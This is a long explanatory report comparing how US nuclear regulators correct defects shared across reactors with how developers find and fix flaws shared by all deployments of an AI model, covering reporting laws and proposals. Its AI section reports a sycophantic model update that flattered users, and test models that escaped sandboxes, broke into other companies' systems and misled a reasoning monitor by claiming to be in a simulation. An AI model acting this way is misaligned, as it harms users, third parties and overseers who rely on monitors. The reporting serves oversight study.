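The order specified a capability and let licensees choose the equipment, so they could start buying before engineers had analyzed every possible disaster. The same pump can help after a flood, an earthquake or an electrical failure that nobody predicted. Plants that use standard fittings can also borrow equipment from each other. But FLEX depends greatly on workers, who may have to move heavy equipment through debris or floodwater at night while dealing with problems at several reactors at once.

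Most of the post-Fukushima improvements at operating plants were in place by the end of 2016, according to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the commissioners' decision on the final rule. Plants spent the first two years mostly on planning, so many had the equipment installed within about three years of submitting their plans. The Nuclear Energy Institute said the industry had added more than $4 billion of equipment for events beyond the plants' original design, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. That is about $40 million for each of roughly 100 reactors.

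### Two generic issues become part of the response

The NRC was already studying whether earthquake and flood hazards had been underestimated at US plants. Its earthquake study, GI-199, dated from 2005. Companies planning new reactors at existing sites in the central and eastern United States had used up-to-date earthquake estimates, and some of these were higher than the estimates used to design the older reactors at the same sites. The NRC finished a risk assessment in September 2010 and told licensees about it in an information notice.

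In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant harder than its designers had allowed for. Both reactors shut down safely, and inspectors found no significant damage. The event confirmed that an old estimate of earthquake shaking could be too low, but also that a plant could be considerably stronger than its design required.

GI-204 concerned floods from failed dams upstream of plants. NRC staff proposed it in July 2010, and the agency formally accepted it in February 2012, 11 months after Fukushima. Richard Perkins, who had led the screening study, complained to the NRC's inspector general in September 2012. He alleged that the agency had blacked out parts of the study's public version to avoid embarrassment and had used security as a pretext.

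By then the NRC had merged both issues into its Fukushima work. On the day of the three orders, it also used section 50.54(f) to require every licensee to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards with current methods. The flood demand covered rain, rivers and storm surges as well as dams. The NRC's *Generic Issues Program Semiannual Report* gives the position in about April 2017 for earthquakes at 61 sites:

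| Further work on earthquakes | Sites |
|---|---|
| Full analysis of the earthquake risk | 18 |
| Limited evaluation, such as a check of the fuel pool | 34 |
| None | 9 |

Power Magazine reported that the NRC had initially selected 33 plants for the full analysis. In the interim, 34 sites did a quicker check of the equipment needed for a safe shutdown. The NRC concluded from these checks that the plants had enough margin to keep running while the longer studies continued. Licensees had also reported completing 15 upgrades at plants in the central and eastern states.

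All sites had recalculated their flood hazards by then, but plants whose new estimate exceeded the old one had more work to do. The NRC expected to finish reviewing the earthquake studies in 2020, about 15 years after staff proposed GI-199, and the flood assessments by 2021, about 11 years after staff proposed GI-204. The program's target was roughly 7 to 14 years.

Lochbaum (2018), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Safety Dashbored*, reported that only 13.1% of the affected reactors had carried out the fixes for GI-204 six years after the NRC accepted it. The two reactors at South Texas and the one at Callaway in Missouri were the only ones that had completed everything. Progress was slow, but the percentage excludes the recalculations and interim protection, and some assessments were not due until the end of 2018.

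Merging the issues helped because licensees had to answer under oath and could study all their flood risks together. But it also tied dam failure, a fairly narrow problem, to the schedule of a much larger program. If a plant's new flood estimate was worse than the old one, the NRC still had to decide whether to order changes there.

### The vote on the final rule

To turn the 2012 orders into lasting requirements for current and future plants, the NRC proposed a rule, 10 CFR 50.155, in November 2015. The staff sent the commissioners a final draft in December 2016. It went further than the orders:

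- Licensees would have had to protect their FLEX equipment against the recalculated flood and earthquake hazards.
- They would have had to combine the new strategies with their existing emergency procedures, as the NRC staff's draft describes.
- It set requirements for training, drills, staffing and communications.

The commissioners approved the rule two years later, on January 24, 2019, without most of these additions. They voted 3–2 along party lines, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. Chairman Kristine Svinicki and commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright formed the majority, and Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented.

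The majority held that the staff had not met the backfit rule, a point central to Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019). As Vietti-Cook recorded, they reasoned that the orders already gave adequate protection and that no new information had changed this. The compliance exception did not apply either, which left the ordinary backfit test. Under that test, the majority found no basis for expecting the training, drill and staffing requirements to improve safety substantially. For floods and earthquakes, they relied on the plant-by-plant reviews, which could still lead to an order if a site needed one.

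Baran replied in a May 2019 letter to Senator Thomas Carper that, before this decision, the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found that standards based on the new hazards were necessary for adequate protection. If they were, cost would not matter. He added that reviews of individual plants were never meant to replace a rule for all of them, and that old flood estimates would become less reliable as the climate changed. Burns noted that the Fukushima accident had followed from a failure to act on new knowledge of natural hazards, and wrote that it would be "difficult to convince others that the agency has learned those lessons well."

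The two sides also disagreed about what the industry had asked for. Baran said no public comment had questioned the need to protect the equipment. Power Magazine reported that the NRC had largely agreed with plant owners who wanted more flexibility in dealing with the new hazards. Both accounts can be true if the owners objected only to how the equipment was to be protected.

The majority had a reasonable case on drills. The NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* notes that the supporting guidance still includes drills as part of an acceptable way to meet the rule. A licensee can depart from guidance more easily than from a rule, but plants had been following this guidance under the orders.

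Baran's case is stronger for floods, because the same flood could disable both a plant's installed power and its FLEX equipment. Suppose a site has a flood above its old estimate once in 10,000 years, and such a flood would disable all its installed power. If the FLEX equipment is out of the water's reach and works 90% of the time, the plant loses cooling about once in 100,000 years. If the flood also ruins the FLEX equipment, the plant loses cooling once in 10,000 years, as often as it would without that equipment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, about two-thirds of US plants had found flood hazards beyond those they were originally designed for.

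Many licensees had taken the new flood estimates into account in their mitigation strategies before the vote, as the commissioners had told them to in 2015, so it doesn't follow that FLEX equipment would flood at two-thirds of plants. But the rule does not require licensees to keep that protection. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* reported the NRC as saying that work on the hazards would continue outside the rule. The NRC therefore has to argue for stronger protection one site at a time, although the outdated estimates were a problem across the fleet.

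The rule took effect on September 9, 2019. The NRC estimated that it would add costs of about $110,000 per site, or $7.2 million in total, because plants had already paid for the equipment under the orders. The version proposed in 2015 would have cost about $1.7 million per site, or roughly $110 million across the same 65 or so sites. That is less than 3% of what the industry said it had already spent.

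### Changes proposed in 2026

The NRC's current overhaul could change several requirements that date from the two accidents. Its July 2026 proposal would define "beyond design basis event" in the regulations for the first time, Power Magazine reported. The definition is meant to let plants treat these events less strictly than the ones they must be designed to withstand, as they already do under FLEX. The effect on existing plants will depend on which events the NRC classifies as beyond design basis.

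The same proposal would allow more flexible emergency planning for all reactors, including large ones. The size of a planning zone could depend on the danger each reactor poses, and licensees would have more freedom over exercises and public warning systems. This would loosen the uniform approach that the NRC adopted after Three Mile Island, although licensees would still have to show that they could protect the public in an emergency.

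The September proposal would revise the rules on reporting defects and nonemergency events and make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible. According to gHale, the NRC described the changes to defect reporting as a clarification. gHale's summary does not mention 50.155. Neither proposal was final by late October, when the NRC completed a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) called it the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the 2025 executive order. The rule does not change the accident requirements.

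Dropping reports on trivial events could give NRC staff more time for the important ones. In 1977 the NRC received a report of an event at Davis-Besse, but nobody passed on what it meant for other plants. That event had done no damage and looked like an equipment fault, so the NRC would need to be careful about which harmless-looking events it stops asking plants to report.

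## Does fleet-wide correction make reactors safer, and at what cost?

US reactors have fewer dangerous events than they did in 2000, but the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from correcting shared defects. Costs are easier to find for single repairs than for the whole fleet. In March 2026 the NRC cited the improvement in safety when it cut its routine inspections by about 38%, which could make some shared defects harder to find.

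### How the NRC scores near misses

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program estimates how close each event at a US plant came to core damage. The agency set it up in summer 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Its first study screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the current method:

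1. Idaho National Laboratory screens the event reports that plants must send the NRC. About 85% drop out at this stage.
2. An NRC analyst checks the rest, using simple calculations or a risk estimate that inspectors have already made.
3. If an event still looks serious, the analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant to match what happened, including any equipment that was out of service for maintenance.
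4. The model gives a probability of core damage, and the licensee has 30 days to comment on any result above the threshold.

For an event such as a loss of power from the grid, the result is the chance that core damage would have followed. For broken equipment, it is the extra chance of core damage while the equipment was broken. Suppose a faulty diesel generator raises a reactor's core damage frequency by 2 in 100,000 per year. If the fault lasts three months, it adds a 5 in a million chance of core damage. The threshold for a degraded condition is 1 in a million, so this fault is a precursor. If it had lasted two weeks, it would have been just below the threshold. An event that reaches 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor.

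This scoring can miss a widespread defect, because the threshold applies to each reactor separately. A fault that added 5 in 10 million to the chance of core damage at each of 94 reactors would produce no precursors, although the total would be about 1 in 21,000. The program also can't score a problem until someone finds it, so the corrosion at Davis-Besse entered the figures only after workers discovered it in 2002.

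### What the counts show

The absence of severe events since 2002 is the best evidence of improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* lists 26 events from 1969 to 2005 in which the chance of core damage exceeded 1 in 1,000. The last was at Davis-Besse in 2002. At the earlier average rate, the fleet would have had about 15 more between 2003 and 2024. It had none, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the NRC has also changed its methods over the years.

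Counts of all precursors are harder to compare. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports 262 over the same 37 years, or about 71 per decade. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 from 2015 to 2024 and called it the lowest ten-year total in the program's history. The two figures can't both be right under the same counting rules. The NRC's own reports allow a clearer comparison, since an earlier one gives 138 for a decade that included 2010 to 2012.

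Other measures have improved too. According to the NRC, unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985, when there were about 530, and 2007. King (2026), the NRC's executive director, compared the years since 2000 in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. King used "findings" to mean problems that inspectors attribute to a licensee's performance. The NRC grades findings green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious.

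| Measure | Change | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors per year | About 60% lower over 25 years | Few events each year |
| Unplanned shutdowns | About half as many since 2020 as in the first five years | A slight recent rise |
| Findings worse than green | About 70% lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014 | The NRC changed some security thresholds |
| Plant performance measures worse than green | 86% lower over the same periods | Licensees supply the data |

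Reactor closures explain little of the fall in precursors. Thirteen reactors have closed since 2000 and four have started or restarted, so the fleet shrank by about 9%. If precursors fell by 60%, the rate per reactor still fell by about 56%.

However, Hunter found no overall trend in precursors from 2015 to 2024, which suggests that most of the improvement came earlier. The fleet had ten precursors in 2024. Six involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment, and one of those faults counted twice because it affected both reactors at Susquehanna. The 16 diesel precursors from 2022 to 2024 tied the record for a three-year period. The 2024 faults are a reason to look for common weaknesses in maintenance, though they don't point to one shared defect, since they included a failed fan control, a leaking gasket and electrical failures.

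Hunter took the lack of a rising trend as a sign that NRC oversight remained effective. This is weak evidence, because with about seven precursors a year, chance alone can easily move the count up or down by two or three. The number of events is also a poor guide to total risk. Two of the decade's 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the precursor risk.

### Did plants learn from each other?

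*The Accident Sequence Precursor program*, a paper on the program's methods, compared reactor events in 1984–85 with those in 1980–81, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The number of significant precursors was about the same, but events that could start an accident and system failures that operators could not reverse had become somewhat less frequent. Each period was only two years long, and both the program's methods and the reporting rules had changed by 1984, so the comparison can't show how much the industry had learned from the accident.

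Operators of similar plants might learn faster from one another because a lesson from one plant applies more directly to the others. Hunter found that precursors at BWRs, which all share a designer, became less frequent from 2015 to 2024, while those at PWRs showed no trend. But the BWR result only just met the usual statistical standard, which chance alone would meet 5% of the time. Hunter tested nine groups of events, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result 37% of the time.

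Even a clear trend would not show that generic letters caused it. King credited plant modifications, better maintenance, additional safety equipment and the removal of parts whose failure alone could shut down a plant. Some of those changes followed NRC requests, but owners had commercial reasons for others, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Extra equipment also lowers the calculated risk of later faults, so the same broken pump may get a lower risk score than it would have in 2000. Precursors fell to five in 1997, the fewest since 1970, and Travers (1998) likewise said in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* that several factors may have contributed.

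A better test would follow particular defects. Researchers could compare failures of a part covered by a generic letter with failures of similar parts that no letter covered, before and after the NRC sent it. They would still have to account for the fact that the NRC tends to send letters when a problem is unusually bad, so failures might have fallen back toward their average without one.

### The costs of correction and delay

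Some corrections are expensive. The industry said it spent roughly $40 million per reactor on equipment after Fukushima. Delaying a correction can cost more. The two-year shutdown at Davis-Besse cost FirstEnergy about 16 times as much. A total for the fleet would have to exclude maintenance and upgrades that owners wanted anyway, and include the time engineers spent on analyses and replies as well as equipment.

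The industry mainly argues that minor requirements take up time engineers need for major ones. NRC staff had a similar problem, since only about half of the issues they ranked HIGH led to regulatory action.

The Project on Government Oversight drew the opposite conclusion from much the same record. It counted 62 high-priority issues since 1984 and complained that the NRC had dismissed 33 of them without requiring anything. One was water hammer, a pressure surge that can break pipes, which the NRC closed in 1984 with no new requirements for operating plants. The group pointed to five such events at Watts Bar in Tennessee. The count of 33 doesn't settle the argument, because it doesn't show whether the NRC was right to require nothing, and a study can be worth its cost even if it finds that a risk is small.

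The group's figures on unfinished work are stronger evidence of delay. In 1996 it reported that 76 high-priority improvements remained undone across at least 62 plants, and that the NRC had resolved some of the underlying issues as early as 1978. It also counted 389 improvements that licensees said they had made but the NRC had not verified. An unverified improvement may be sound, though the group presented both categories as safety problems. The 76 undone improvements made up about 16% of the combined total. The industry's argument about low-value work is weak for those 76, since the NRC had already studied the problems and settled on remedies.

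Industry resistance also raised the cost of some corrections. Ivan Selin, a former NRC chairman quoted by the group, said companies at first denied a problem with motor-operated valves without investigating it. The NRC then had to spend time and money proving the problem existed, while the valves went uncorrected.

### The smaller inspection program

Every plant gets a set of routine "baseline" inspections, whatever its record. King proposed cutting them in February 2026, after a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. These are the annual hours of direct inspection for a typical site:

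| Area | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Corrective action, performance data and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Across 54 plants, the saving would be about 42,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 21 people. King compared the old total with the 2,165 hours the NRC planned in 2000. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls that comparison somewhat misleading because the hours peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The new total is about 48% below that peak.

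The commissioners approved the plan on March 25, 2026, with changes. King had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners chose every three years. That averages 58 hours a year, down from 280. They also kept a separate team inspection of each licensee's system for finding and correcting problems, which King had wanted to merge into other work. A smaller team will do it every three years instead of every two. At least two resident inspectors will remain at each site.

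The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a finding in a public inspection report. Under King's criteria, a problem generally must have an actual effect, such as making a safety system inoperable. A loss of safety margin that leaves the system operable is "minor", though the licensee must still correct it.

The NRC bases its case on the improved safety record and on how seldom some inspections find anything serious. For example, inspectors made 12 white findings under the corrective action procedure in ten years, none of them during team inspections. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, reviewed 84 findings worse than green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% came from equipment problems, follow-up of events or resident inspectors' annual checks of how licensees handled problems, and the other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness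 and radiation safety.

Those figures support smaller engineering inspections better than they support the rest of the plan. Security and emergency preparedness lose 48% and 56% of their hours, although routine inspections in those areas did find serious problems. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the cuts on the grounds that licensees' programs were mature and yielded few findings, according to Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America...*

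### Finding shared defects with fewer inspections

Inspectors can find faults that cause no trouble until an accident, such as the poorly tested Hemyc fire barrier at Shearon Harris. Marzano (2026) argued in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that most engineering findings are minor because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing but has not yet failed. By that reasoning, a low count of serious findings is a poor measure of the inspections' value. Marzano and Crowell both wanted to keep the engineering inspection annual. King's paper itself lists missed hidden defects and later detection of declining safety among the possible drawbacks.

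The new recording threshold could also hide problems shared by several plants. Suppose ten plants use the same pump, and its seal is wearing out faster than expected at each one. If every pump still works, inspectors may classify all ten cases as minor, and the details may stay in the companies' internal records. Crowell warned that some problems would now appear only in those records. A design error that removes confidence that a system will work would still count as more than minor, so the risk of missing a shared problem is greatest for gradual wear and small losses of margin.

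Some of the changes could help, such as letting small teams choose equipment with recent problems instead of repeating old reviews. If a company runs part of its emergency planning centrally for several plants, inspectors will check that part once instead of at each site. This saves effort, but an error they miss would affect all of those plants. The plan reduces the time for reviewing boric acid corrosion, based on inspectors' views and industry performance. The NRC had also dropped a corrosion procedure two years before corrosion was discovered at Davis-Besse.

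Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, told CNN that the reduction was not wrong in itself but needed careful evaluation. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems that plant operators had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Crowell raised a broader concern, recalling that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had criticized the NRC for concentrating on new licenses at the expense of operating plants. The agency is again shifting resources toward licensing.

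The NRC plans to assess the changes by December 2028, and the commissioners said it could restore inspections if safety declined significantly. Precursor counts will be little help by then, because the fleet would have only about 15 in two years at the recent rate. A 30% increase would add four or five, which could easily be chance, and the NRC might also discover fewer precursors with fewer inspections. Crowell asked the staff to choose indicators in advance and give examples of results that would show the cuts had weakened oversight.

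## How are flaws shared by all deployments of an AI model found and fixed today?

Two copies of an AI model have more in common than any two reactors, so a flaw in one copy is usually in all of them. In the best-documented cases, developers learned of the flaw from users or from another company's disclosure, after their own tests had missed it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can often correct every copy within days or weeks, but it can't correct copies that other people have downloaded. US state laws on AI incidents don't require the developer to tell every organization that uses the model or to confirm that the correction worked, and EU law requires this only in part.

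### Where the flaw can be

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text using billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the developer saves them in a file. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3, a model from the US company Anthropic, had become worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging file and that the company could see no way for the model's behavior to drift (comment reproduced in Willison, 2024).

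Deployments can share system instructions and serving software as well as the model's weights. System instructions are text that the model receives before the user's first message, such as rules about tone or length. Serving software sends each request to a server, runs the model's calculation and picks the words of the reply. A flaw in the weights affects every deployment of the model, while faulty instructions affect only the products that include them, and a serving fault may affect only some servers.

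Rare flaws are hard to find before release. Suppose a flaw in the weights shows up in one conversation in a million. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day, the flaw will appear about 100 times a day.

### The sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

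OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked useful separately. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the favorable results. Users' approval was poor evidence here because people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them.

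By Sunday, April 27, monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was complete about four days after the rollout ended, partly because OpenAI had an acceptable earlier version to restore. A developer would not have one if every version had the flaw.

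### Faults outside the weights

In August and September 2025, three faults in the infrastructure that serves Claude made its answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Reach | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | September 4 to 18 |
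| Stray words or characters appeared in answers | August 25 | Three models, on Anthropic's own service only | By September 2 |
| A software error sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5 and probably some use of two other models | September 4 to 12 |

Clinton's argument about the unchanging file did not rule out faults like these. By 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, each needing its own adjustments. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's less than 0.0004%. A customer who tested Claude through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, so a good result in one deployment did not show that the others were working properly.

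Anthropic took about a month to correct the first of three overlapping faults. Its tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. The overlap between the faults also produced contradictory complaints.

On September 9, Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) reported that the first fault had affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The company published the 16% peak in a longer account on September 17. It marked the incident resolved that day, before the routing correction had reached all of Amazon's service. According to FAUN.dev, that happened on September 18, though few Amazon customers can have noticed the delay.

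A second series of faults, in spring 2026, affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug after 15 days.
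- On April 16, it added a system instruction that limited the length of replies. It removed the instruction after four days.

Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API did not have these problems. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the length limit, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one measure. InfoQ (2026) reported that many of the company's staff also used different versions of the software from the public. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code before researching it. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in that analysis, but it describes the same symptoms.

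### When models entered real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

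The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The company stopped all such tests on the first day of the review and began notifying the affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it had reached by the time of the report had not noticed anything. Meta confirmed a similar incident on August 5, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was still investigating.

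Anthropic and Meta both used Irregular as an outside test supplier. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving its model internet access, according to Gold's CNN report *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. The search found no other case as serious. Anthropic described this search in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

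In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. In September it concluded instead that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous.

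A separate case supports the second diagnosis. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Sealing off the test environment would have prevented the other incidents, but the model's tendency to take unauthorized actions would have remained in its weights.

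In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training and warned that the simulation's results might not carry over to real systems.

Outside checks have been limited. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent research group, wide access for at least eight weeks. METR and another group, Redwood Research, examined the OpenAI case, but Mission Local reported that the two groups had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had fixed the problem.

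### What each correction reaches

A developer's options for fixing a flaw depend on who controls the copy of the model. In a hosted deployment, the developer or a cloud company runs the model and customers send it requests. Some customers "pin" their product to a dated version so that updates don't change how it behaves. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and run the model independently.

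| Correction | Hosted, current version | Hosted, pinned to an old version | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Everyone, once all servers have switched | Nobody, unless the customer changes versions | Operators who reload an older file |
| Change the system instructions | Everyone using that product | Only products whose instructions the developer controls | Operators who copy the change |
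| Add a filter | All requests that pass through it | The same, if the developer applies it to old versions | Operators who install it and leave it on |
| Retrain | Everyone, once the new version replaces the old | Nobody, until the customer changes versions | Operators who download the new file |
| Withdraw the model | Everyone | Everyone, though their products may stop working | New downloads only |

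Pinning a model version protects a customer from new flaws in the weights but keeps the old ones. It gives little protection from faults in the serving system, since the old version may run on the same servers as newer ones.

Filters are useful when retraining would take too long, but their quality varies. Anthropic ran its security tests without the filters it puts on released models. It later calculated that one set of filters would have blocked the three main incidents and another would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too.

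Operators of an open-source model can reload an older version, but the developer can't do it for them and may not know who they are. Discussing the GPT-4o case, the commentator Roetzer said more broadly of open-source models that "you can't roll these things back," according to the Marketing AI Institute.

### Who must be told

The EU AI Act has the broadest reporting duty. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Meta declined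 to sign the code in 2025.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but doesn't require them to tell the public. These incidents cover deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some dangerously deceptive behavior by a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

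The law also excludes behavior during safety tests like OpenAI's. At a hearing in August, a state official said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, and Mission Local found that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Nuclear licensees, by comparison, must report many events in which nobody is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI says a report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI's list does not include a fix for the flaw. If an outsider has modified the model, the developer may explain the limits of what it knows (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE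 Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). Models with open weights will often be in this situation. Amendments signed in March 2026 let the state's financial regulator write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

Companies also share information voluntarily. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement that covers exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, found it unclear how much companies used the agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, according to Anthropic.

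More rules may follow. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, the state announced its next steps toward mandatory standards. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

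No current reporting duty requires the developer of a flawed general-purpose model to notify everyone who deploys it. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 53 requires developers to keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on their models, but does not require them to announce each flaw. For "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, Article 20 requires a provider that finds its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and to inform deployers "where applicable". The EU has moved to postpone most of its high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026.

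None of them requires the developer to confirm that a correction works in each deployment, either. The EU code's final report comes closest, but it goes to the AI Office and covers only serious incidents. A business whose product relied on Sonnet 4 in August 2025 would have had to notice the bad answers itself or wait for the status page update in September.

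## Which parts of the nuclear process would work for AI models?

Graded notices, limits set in advance and public closure records would work for AI models with little change. Mandatory replies would help too, but in the United States they would need new legislation. Shared testing bodies could do much of the technical work if the companies they test don't control them. The NRC's ranking formula would be much less useful, because nobody has good figures for the harm that one AI failure causes.

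### What others have proposed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Only a small, recent group of them concerns domestic safety regulation. These recommend a single outside oversight body, risk thresholds set in advance and a way to learn from incidents. Hatz lists differences that limit the comparison, such as the speed of AI development and the difficulty of monitoring software, but argues that finding out that a nuclear method would fail for AI is still useful.

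*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for correcting flaws. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", which consists of claims and evidence that the model does not pose certain extreme dangers. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model, look for the cause and require all relevant developers to make changes, including those whose models had not failed.

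Ortega modeled these powers on those of the NRC and US regulators of aviation and dangerous biological research, arguing that AI could also kill thousands of people within months. A similar worst case is a good reason for urgency, but it doesn't show that the same methods would correct an AI flaw. The definition of an incident also gives developers a reason to make few claims, as Ortega acknowledges, and it excludes ordinary flaws unrelated to national security.

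Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power. They distinguish flaws from incidents, which are events that caused or could have caused harm, and found that nuclear reporting appears to cover both. They also recommend considering ways for companies, employees and users to report near misses, which are far more common than accidents. They did not study whether the benefits of reporting would outweigh the costs. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that AI still has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses.

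Neither Ortega nor Wei and Heim explain how anyone would decide that a flaw is closed. The following example includes that step and uses invented numbers. The example's division of work and the judgments that follow it are inferences from the nuclear record rather than published proposals.

### One flaw from report to closure

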